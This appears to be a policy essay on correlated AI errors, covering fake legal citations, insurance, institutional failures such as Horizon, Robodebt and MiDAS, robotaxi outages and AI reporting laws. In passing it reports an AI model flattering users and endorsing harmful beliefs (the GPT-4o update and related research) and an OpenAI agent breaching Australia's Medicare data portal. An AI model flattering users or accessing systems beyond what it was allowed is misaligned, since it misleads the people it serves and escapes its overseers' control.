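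The researcher Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, keeps a public list of court decisions worldwide that deal with such material. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involved lawyers:

| Year | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, concludes that the penalties have failed to deter lawyers. Individual fines in the federal cases Rodriguez collected ranged from $250 to $7,500. Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. A lawyer who saves $300 worth of time by not checking a brief, and who expects to pay $3,000 if caught, comes out ahead if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. This calculation leaves out the embarrassment and the risk to the lawyer's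 licence, but Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 cases.

Rodriguez proposes changing the federal rule on false filings. Courts would ask whether a lawyer had acted reasonably, whereas some now require proof of bad faith. They could more easily order the lawyer to pay the other side's costs, and lawyers would lose the 21 days they now have to withdraw invented cases without a penalty. Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried a schedule of charges for each infraction, which at least makes the penalty grow with the number of errors. According to ComplexDiscovery, the court used the schedule to fine one lawyer $2,000 in December 2025.

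The rising counts don't prove that penalties had no effect, because far more lawyers were using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented cases. The list covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so nobody knows what fraction of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases.

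A more informative comparison is between lawyers, who can lose a licence, and people who represent themselves, who have none. Lawyers were involved in about 39% of the American cases in 2025, based on Vaquill's count and the total of 526 in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Subtracting the earlier years from Vaquill's overall total gives a similar share for 2026. If the threat to their licences had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have fallen. But lawyers may have taken up AI faster than everyone else, which could have kept their share up, so this is only weak evidence against deterrence.

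The quarterly counts then began to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's list had grown to 2,334 cases by late November 2026, but that the quarterly counts for the year were 462, 435, 376 and, for the unfinished fourth quarter, 117. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with around 200. Some recent decisions have probably not reached the list yet, which would exaggerate the fall.

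Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for reducing the error. If that's right, developers did more to reduce it than the lawyers whom courts were fining, as people who trust in a central fix would expect. Fear of penalties may still have helped, such as by pushing law firms to pay for more reliable products, but the counts can't separate its effect from that of better models and tools.

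Developers would not have learned much from the court records. Vaquill found that the tool was only "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. A victim who lost a case over an invented citation often couldn't prove which model had produced it, and so might need Lior's market-share rule.

Some lawyers kept citing false cases after a warning. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He cited another false case when he answered the judge's questions about the brief, and another in a later brief. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, which was the harshest penalty in the case, although only the lawyer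 could have prevented the mistake. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Paying for specialist software didn't fully protect lawyers either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools, though newer versions may do better. Judges, who are supposed to catch these errors, have also made them. In October 2026, a federal appeals court removed a case from a Mississippi judge whose clerk had used AI to draft an order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order quoted legislation that didn't exist and cited statements by fictitious people.

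The problem also occurs outside America. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October.

An invented case is also the easiest kind of legal error to catch. Hicks describes free software that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million, but the software can't tell whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument. Of 3,609 errors in an analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescribed real ones and 20% were false quotations. Hicks also cites tests in which the strongest models gave up points their client could have defended, or relied on rulings that a higher court had set aside. A judge may never notice mistakes like these, so the chance of a penalty is lower. By Becker's reasoning, courts would need a larger penalty to have the same effect, but a large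 fine would be harsh for a mistake that looks like ordinary bad lawyering.

### Why insurers need independent claims

Insurance could, in principle, solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the law made the developer with £300 million buy cover for the full £1 billion, and the insurer could observe how careful the developer was. A fair premium would be £100 million with no care, £50 million with some care and £20 million with full care. Including the cost of care, the developer would pay a total of £100 million, £60 million or £42 million. These totals equal the costs to society, so it would choose full care. It wouldn't buy the cover voluntarily, because under strict liability it could go uninsured at an expected cost of £25 million.

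Insurance also requires someone willing to sell it. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the insurer will seldom see more than 130. By the formula for correlated errors, a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of policies raises the standard deviation to about 100.

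An average correlation that small can still allow for a rare year of very high claims. For example, each policy might have a 0.9% chance of a claim in 99 years out of 100, and a 10.9% chance in the remaining year, when a widely used model fails. The insurer would get about 90 claims in an ordinary year and about 1,090 in the bad one. If it set its premiums from ten years of records, there would be a 90% chance that those records included no bad year.

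Growing larger is the usual answer to unpredictable claims, and it stops working when they are correlated:

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,950 |

If claims are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims falls from 100% of the expected number to 1% as the insurer grows, but with a correlation of 0.01 between claims, it never falls much below 100%. Selling policies in more countries and industries doesn't help if the customers all run nearly identical systems, as a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review points out.

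In November 2026, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published a study of this danger, *The AI resilience challenge*. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*, the study distinguishes two ways AI losses can spread. Concentration means that many organisations depend on one supplier, so one interruption affects them all. Correlation, in the study's narrower sense, means that systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways because they rely on similar data, designs or assumptions. This connection may become visible only as a pattern across claims, complaints and lawsuits against seemingly unrelated organisations.

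Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* describes a study commissioned by the insurer Zurich. The researchers conclude that companies that spread their work across several AI suppliers may have a false sense of security. They based this on 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own managers. Such interviews are good evidence of what insurers worry about, but they can't measure how often the worry comes true.

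The tests in which different companies' models made many of the same mistakes give the conclusion some independent support. The correlations between the models' errors were often around 0.4. The correlation between insurance claims should be much lower, because policyholders give their models different work and most errors don't lead to a claim. Even so, a correlation of 0.01 between claims would be enough to cause the trouble described above for an insurer with 10,000 policies.

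Insurers may be unusually well placed to notice a shared error because they see claims from many companies that don't share information with each other. But their claims staff would have to record which model was involved, and the court cases suggest that people often don't record it.

### What insurers now cover

Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises an attempt by the economist Martin Eling, also at St. Gallen, to sort AI risks by how insurable they are. Insurers can probably cover operational errors that have clear causes and limited costs. Failures that hit many organisations at once and losses for which nobody is clearly responsible are much harder to insure. Eling recommends narrow policies with low limits, and wants insurers to examine how a customer tests and supervises its models before pricing a policy. If they did,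 insurance could reward care in the way the £1 billion example requires.

Many insurers have begun limiting what they cover. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from companies' policies, according to HWSW's *Túl nagy kockázat a biztosítótársaságoknak az AI*, relaying a Financial Times report. Insurers said they could survive any single payout but were more afraid of thousands of related claims at once.

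Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use an optional standard form from ISO, which drafts policy wording for them, to exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The form applies to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* also reports that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 towards either covering AI explicitly or excluding it altogether. Their policies had previously not mentioned AI, which left room to argue that they covered it.

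Companies can still buy separate cover. The Royal Gazette lists AI policies from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, and the Lloyd's of London market has one for losses from AI hallucinations. These policies suit the independent errors that Eling considers insurable. The Gazette also quotes a warning from the reinsurer Gallagher Re that a critical flaw in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once. cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* reports a similar warning from Swiss Re about shared technology suppliers in general. These warnings matter because insurers that fear a bad year normally pass some of the risk to reinsurers.

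An exclusion can strengthen deterrence or weaken it, depending on who loses the cover. A large hospital group that has to pay for its model's errors itself has more reason to check the model's work. A small software company without cover may go bankrupt, which leaves its victims unpaid and gives it no more reason to be careful than before. Lior points out that insurance also has a drawback, moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay. An insurer that never examines its customers' models would make that worse.

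Nobody has a reliable figure for the largest plausible loss. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites an estimate of about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe. The estimate comes from AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and so benefits if customers take the risk seriously. Most developers and many insurers would be unable to pay damages of that size.

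Governments may have to cover part of such a loss. In Swissinfo's *'AI will bring huge productivity improvements'*, Swiss Re's chief executive, Andreas Berger, said the worst cyber losses would be too large for any one company to bear, so insurers cap what they will pay and are discussing wider cover with the public sector. A public guarantee would at least compensate the victims. But if it were free, developers could again ignore any harm beyond what they could pay themselves, so the government would need to charge careless developers more than careful ones.

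## Do institutions find and correct an error repeated in thousands of cases?

When neither the threat of a penalty nor a second check stops an error, an institution has to learn about it from the harm. In principle, a shared error should be easy to find this way because many people can report it. In the earlier example of 1,000 offices with the same defect, the first report arrived after about five weeks. Real errors can last much longer. Large computer systems in Britain, Australia and the United States each produced false accusations over money against thousands of people, for periods ranging from 22 months to about 20 years.

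None of the three systems was a modern AI model. Britain's Horizon was accounting software, and the other two applied fixed rules to income records. The harm spread because the errors were repeated, but it lasted longer because of concealment and official stubbornness.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing the Horizon software in its branches in about September 1999. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the sub-postmaster who ran it under contract had to make up the difference.

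Bugs sometimes made Horizon's figure wrong. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), sub-postmasters could not dispute the figure within the system. They had to ring a helpline, and the Post Office then treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. Some sub-postmasters paid with their own or borrowed money. Others falsified their accounts to hide a shortfall they couldn't pay, and the Post Office prosecuted them for it.

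According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands more responsible for losses that never happened. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

People noticed the problem early. Some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the software, knew before the launch that it could show false losses. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had it. According to a 2001 fault record, Royal Mail engineers had visited a branch and seen "phantom" transactions, but Fujitsu still blamed users.

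Horizon had many faults, which made the pattern harder for outsiders to see. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, and the judge found that 22 bugs had lasting effects on branch accounts. One bug lasted about five months in 2010, and another affected branches from 2000 to 2010. One entry covers faults that earlier repairs introduced.

Each sub-postmaster saw only the shortfall at their own branch. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that could have been used to connect the cases, but the Court of Appeal knew of no earlier trial in which the Post Office had disclosed it. Fujitsu could also change a branch's records without telling the sub-postmaster, and the change would look as if the sub-postmaster had made it.

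In 2010, staff from both organisations discussed a bug affecting about 40 branches. A note for the meeting listed the risks of each possible repair, including that branches might realise Horizon could lose data. That August a senior Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, considered an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt its prosecutions. His report also cited past prosecutions as support for the view that sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But those prosecutions had relied on Horizon, so they could not independently confirm its figures, just as a second copy of an AI model cannot independently confirm the first one's answer.

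Individual appeals didn't expose any of this. Two of the 42 people whose cases reached the Court of Appeal in 2021 had appealed before and lost. A defendant without the error log had little evidence to challenge a system that the prosecution called reliable.

Sub-postmasters finally succeeded by acting together. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly reported on the problems with Horizon, and sub-postmasters formed a campaign group. About 555 claimants later sued together and obtained internal documents that individual defendants had never seen. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions.

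The investigation is still incomplete. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair said that five volumes of the report were still to come (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had earlier assumed that the version of Horizon now in use was more reliable, but in 2025 he warned that new evidence might undermine that assumption.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

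Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, so the student appears to have earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits and to have hidden it. The same mistake can happen to anyone with irregular work, but The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the royal commission, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

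*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission into Robodebt, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims.

Unlike in the Horizon cases, many people who appealed Robodebt demands won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, but that the scheme carried on. A successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The department could have challenged them at a higher level, where a ruling would have been public,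 but it didn't.

The scheme had drawn widespread public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept averaging until November 2019, when a case in the Federal Court forced it to concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero. The concession had taken nearly three years, but the decision covering everyone followed within months. The single algorithm was easier to inspect than many would have been, as Hedden and Raghavan argue, but this didn't help until a court examined it.

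### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it switched on in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly across the weeks of the quarter. It could therefore flag people who had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of those weeks.

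MiDAS then sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. Certain answers, or no reply, automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, published by FindLaw. Anyone who didn't protest within 30 days faced repayment and penalties. People who had moved or no longer checked the agency's website might first learn of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund.

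The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

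Overall, the state reversed about 70% of the findings. The better-known figure of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only the cases the state had reviewed by then. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but hadn't intended to cheat, so MiDAS had often wrongly labeled a genuine overpayment as fraud. The agency demanded that people accused of fraud pay roughly five times the benefits they had received, according to reporting cited in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

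Human investigators seem to have helped, though they missed nearly 10,000 wrong findings. The table can't show how much they helped, because the agency may have sent them a different kind of case.

Appeals resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. They were also slow, and the backlog of unemployment appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

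In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts that the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency finally read what he had submitted and declared its findings void, and it later returned his money. His protest took almost ten months to succeed and corrected only his own case.

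In August 2015 the agency's director turned off the automatic fraud decisions after its own staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and official at the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody listened. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the director that a computer could not make such findings alone. She disputed this, although she had already stopped the practice.

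Repairing the damage from MiDAS took much longer than stopping the system, which required only one decision. The state did not finish its review until August 2017, and the review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Similarly, a developer can quickly correct an AI model's future answers, but someone may still have to find and reverse thousands of past decisions.

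### Why winning appeals wasn't enough

The people who hear an appeal decide whether one decision was right, and they don't have to find out how many others received the same decision for the same reason.

Detecting the error would have taken only simple statistics. Suppose that 10% of appeals against a sound method for finding fraud succeed. The first ten appeals against such a method would then all succeed only about once in ten billion times. An appeals office that recorded which method led to each decision could therefore have raised the alarm after the first ten appeals against a new method all succeeded, provided that the cases were unconnected and typical of the rest. The office would also have needed someone with the authority to stop the method.

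These histories support the pessimists' claim that institutions can discover a shared error too late. But the pessimists mostly expect delays because nobody connects the cases. Sub-postmasters, Australian tribunal members and Michigan staff all saw that something was wrong, and the organisations in charge defended their systems anyway. This better supports the third position, that the failure lies in how organisations handle warnings. The optimists can add that failures corrected quickly seldom lead to public inquiries, so famous scandals are a poor guide to how long corrections usually take.

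A hospital that rents an AI model has less reason to defend it than the Post Office had to defend Horizon, since the hospital can blame the supplier and switch to another model. But the supplier may have as much to lose as the Post Office did. A language model's errors may also be harder to recognise than Robodebt's, because the same mistake can appear in different wording each time and nobody can find the faulty rule by reading the model's instructions.

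### What organisations learn from failure

To learn from an error, an organisation has to find it and then change something that makes the next failure less likely. Research on airlines suggests that organisations learn little from repeated errors.

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether American commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997 learned more from errors with varied causes or from errors with similar causes. They measured learning by how much an airline's rate of accidents and less serious incidents fell, allowing for other influences.

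One of their examples of varied causes is a 1997 Southwest accident. Birds entered an engine, the pilot wrongly abandoned the take-off, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain. Investigators listed six causes in all. They listed only one for a 1995 Delta accident, in which a flight attendant was hurt in turbulence because they had not sat down.

Airlines whose errors had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that managers blame the pilot and stop there when an error has one simple cause, but look deeper when it has a strange mixture of causes. An executive told the researchers about two accidents at one airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline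 realised that its pressure for on-time departures had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry.

The benefit was mainly limited to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology.

If this applies to AI, many copies of one error may only make people more confident in a bad explanation. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters much as pilots had been blamed. Horizon's faults were varied, but to head office each one looked like a sub-postmaster with missing money. The Post Office could have learned from the differences between the faults only if it had investigated their causes.

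Rocket launches seem to offer more encouraging evidence. *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used the records of organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. It found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. The more launches an organisation had lost, the more likely its next one was to succeed.

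*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on the usual method behind such findings. That method found strong evidence of learning even in artificial data in which nobody had learned anything.

For example, suppose 100 companies each launch two rockets, and every launch has a 50% chance of failure, whatever happened before. About 50 companies fail the first time. Around 25 of those succeed the second time, so the group's success rate rises from zero to 50%. An analyst who compares each company with its own past could conclude that the companies had learned a great deal from failure, even though the improvement was due to chance.

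Using improved methods, the same researchers studied liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. The rocket result is therefore not a reliable measure of how much people learn from a failure. Rocket engineers may still have learned something, and airline accident rates did fall for decades.

Organisations may also ignore errors that do no harm at the time. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* finds that from 1990 to 2007, airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. According to Newswise, the study covered 64 American airlines, and one of the researchers said that potentially hazardous errors occur on 68% of flights. Many shared AI errors probably resemble the near misses that airlines ignored. If a pharmacist catches a model's wrong dose, the patient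 is unharmed and the pharmacist has little reason to report the error, even though the next pharmacist may miss it.

### Quick repairs

AI developers can sometimes act much faster than any of these institutions did. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even about bad ideas or harmful beliefs.

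According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had recognised the problem by April 27 and changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier version in every deployment, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed about two days to notice the fault and two more to remove it.

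According to the same account, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests that could block a release checked specifically for flattery. Users noticed quickly because the flattery was blatant, and many posted examples online, but a subtle error about a rare drug would not attract that kind of attention.

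That version didn't return, but the underlying tendency was older than the update, so the rollback couldn't remove it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had found that five AI assistants from several companies all tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had more trouble fixing an error. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children in Austin, Texas. The city's school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 cases after the school year began in August. A federal regulator opened an investigation in October, after a similar incident in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software by November 17 and in December issued a formal recall of about 3,000 vehicles. In this kind of recall, the company sends out new software, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

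The school district reported more violations after the update, and a second federal agency began investigating in January 2026. Waymo could give every car the same repair at once, but that didn't guarantee the repair would work. The bus cameras mattered because they gave the district evidence that didn't come from Waymo.

| | Time to notice | Time to repair | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
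| GPT-4o | 2 days | 2 days | That version did not, but milder flattery was already common |
| Waymo and school buses | About 2 months | About 1 month | Yes, soon after the update |
| MiDAS | 22 months | Automatic findings stopped at once; past cases took 2 more years | Not in the same form |
| Horizon | Some staff knew before launch | About 20 years to a court ruling | Possibly, in the current version |

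The first Waymo time runs from the first violations in Austin to the October investigation, and the second runs from that investigation to the software update. Waymo's engineers may have known about the violations before the investigation.

Central repair can be fast, as the optimists say, but only two cases show this, and one of those repairs didn't fully work. In both cases, outsiders could see and record the fault, and the company had no prosecutions to defend.

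### A duty to report

Some American states now require AI developers to report certain failures. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers can be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

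New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A 72-hour deadline instead of a 15-day one would make a modest difference to a common, low-level error. The 1,000 offices that share a defect would make about 8 errors in 72 hours and 41 in 15 days. The time before the defect is discovered would usually matter more, and neither deadline limits it. A developer that avoids looking for a defect may never trigger either deadline.

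Illinois has tried to deal with that through a law, signed in July 2026, that makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An outside auditor might find a warning that managers had ignored, such as Geskey's advice about MiDAS or the testers' unease about GPT-4o. But yearly audits are too infrequent to catch most errors early, and an auditor who studies only the developer may miss what happens in its customers' offices.

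The reporting laws cover few of the errors that worry hospitals and courts. California's definition of a reportable incident concentrates on catastrophic risks, on deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and on models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A model that gave 1,000 clinics the same wrong dose would probably fall outside it. When a developer does have to report, the report goes to the state and is exempt from public-records requests, so a clinic using the model might never see it. Airlines could learn from one another's accidents partly because investigators publish their findings.

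When no law requires disclosure, it depends on the developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

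That delay was roughly six times as long as California allows, though part of it may have passed before OpenAI understood what had happened. The American laws probably wouldn't have helped, since the harm was minor and those laws don't require a developer to tell a foreign government. The breach was also a single incident, and the victim was a national government well able to demand answers. A small clinic that received one wrong answer from a model would be much less likely to find out that other clinics had received it too.

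## Could failures that arrive together exceed the capacity to recover?

Simultaneous failures are hard to recover from because many organisations need the same spare capacity within the same few hours. Even an obvious error with a known fix may then do a lot of harm before anyone is free to correct it.

### A queue for help

Driverless taxis are a good example because they stop and signal a person for help when their software can't determine what to do. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs three minutes of remote help once an hour. That is 3,000 minutes of help an hour, enough to keep 50 people busy on average. If the requests arrive at random times and the team has 70 people, only about 1 request in 200 has to wait.

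Now suppose that all 1,000 cars ask at the same moment. There is no more work than before, but the 70 helpers need about 43 minutes to get through it (3,000 / 70), and the average car waits about 20 minutes. Employing enough people for such a moment would be expensive, because most of them would usually have nothing to do:

| Helpers | Share of their time in use normally | Time to clear 1,000 requests |
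|---|---|---|
| 70 | 71% | 43 minutes |
| 150 | 33% | 20 minutes |
| 300 | 17% | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3 minutes |

A much milder surge can also overwhelm the team. Suppose each car needs help after every 30 minutes of driving instead of every hour. The fleet would make about 33 requests a minute, but 70 helpers can answer only about 23. The queue would grow until about 300 cars were stopped, and would level off only because stopped cars don't make new requests. That is six times the usual number, since normally about 50 cars would be waiting for help or receiving it.

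### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

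Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above usual, replies slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

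This resembles the milder surge more than the case where every car asks at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That allows at most 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour. The number on duty during the blackout may have been different, and Waymo's filing doesn't say how long a typical request takes, so we can't use the example to predict how long cars should have waited.

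The city's emergency staff then had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

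Some robotaxis also blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for assistants who handle each car separately, so a real queue may take longer to clear than the arithmetic implies.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025), called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software. Asking a person to confirm a doubtful decision is a form of redundancy. It had worked in smaller outages but failed when too many cars needed it at the same time.

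Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. This is much cheaper than employing hundreds of extra assistants. But people then check fewer of the cars' decisions, so if the software misjudges dark junctions, more of those mistakes will get through.

### When the same fault disables the backup

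On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors opened, but several passengers were on busy elevated roads and didn't dare get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger who called customer service repeatedly and got no answer.

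Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably failed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same explanation and adds that losing contact triggered a safety rule that stopped the cars where they were. Neither account is an official finding.

If they are right, extra helpers would have made no difference, because the fault that stopped the cars also cut off contact with the people who could have restarted them. The safety rule makes sense for a single car, since other drivers can go around it. When about 100 cars followed the rule on the same evening, they blocked main roads, and other vehicles ran into some of them.

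Waymo was back in service in most of San Francisco the next day, but according to the Chinese commentary, Apollo Go was still suspended in Wuhan in July. A draft national standard would require driverless cars to cope on their own when they lose contact or remote help fails. This would make them less dependent on remote support, but every car in a fleet would still run the same software.

A much larger failure occurred on July 19, 2024, when the company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its security software that contained an ordinary defect. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

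CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Optimists about central repair have this kind of rollback in mind, and it prevented further crashes. But many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't start properly and download the correction, so somebody had to delete the faulty file from each one by hand. Suppose an airline has 10,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes. Each technician has 125 hours of work, or about three weeks. The airline can't easily borrow technicians from other companies, because those companies have crashed computers too.

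Developers can limit this danger by sending each update to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a gradual release only helps if the defect appears early.

### Seven outages in a week

In November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had technical failures within about a week. The FAA's failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix. It had begun installing the fix over the summer, and months of gradual release had not exposed the defect.

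The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Outages sometimes cluster by chance. If outages this newsworthy happened independently an average of twice a week, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. Reporters may also pay more attention to small failures, such as Marriott's sign-in problem, after a few large ones.

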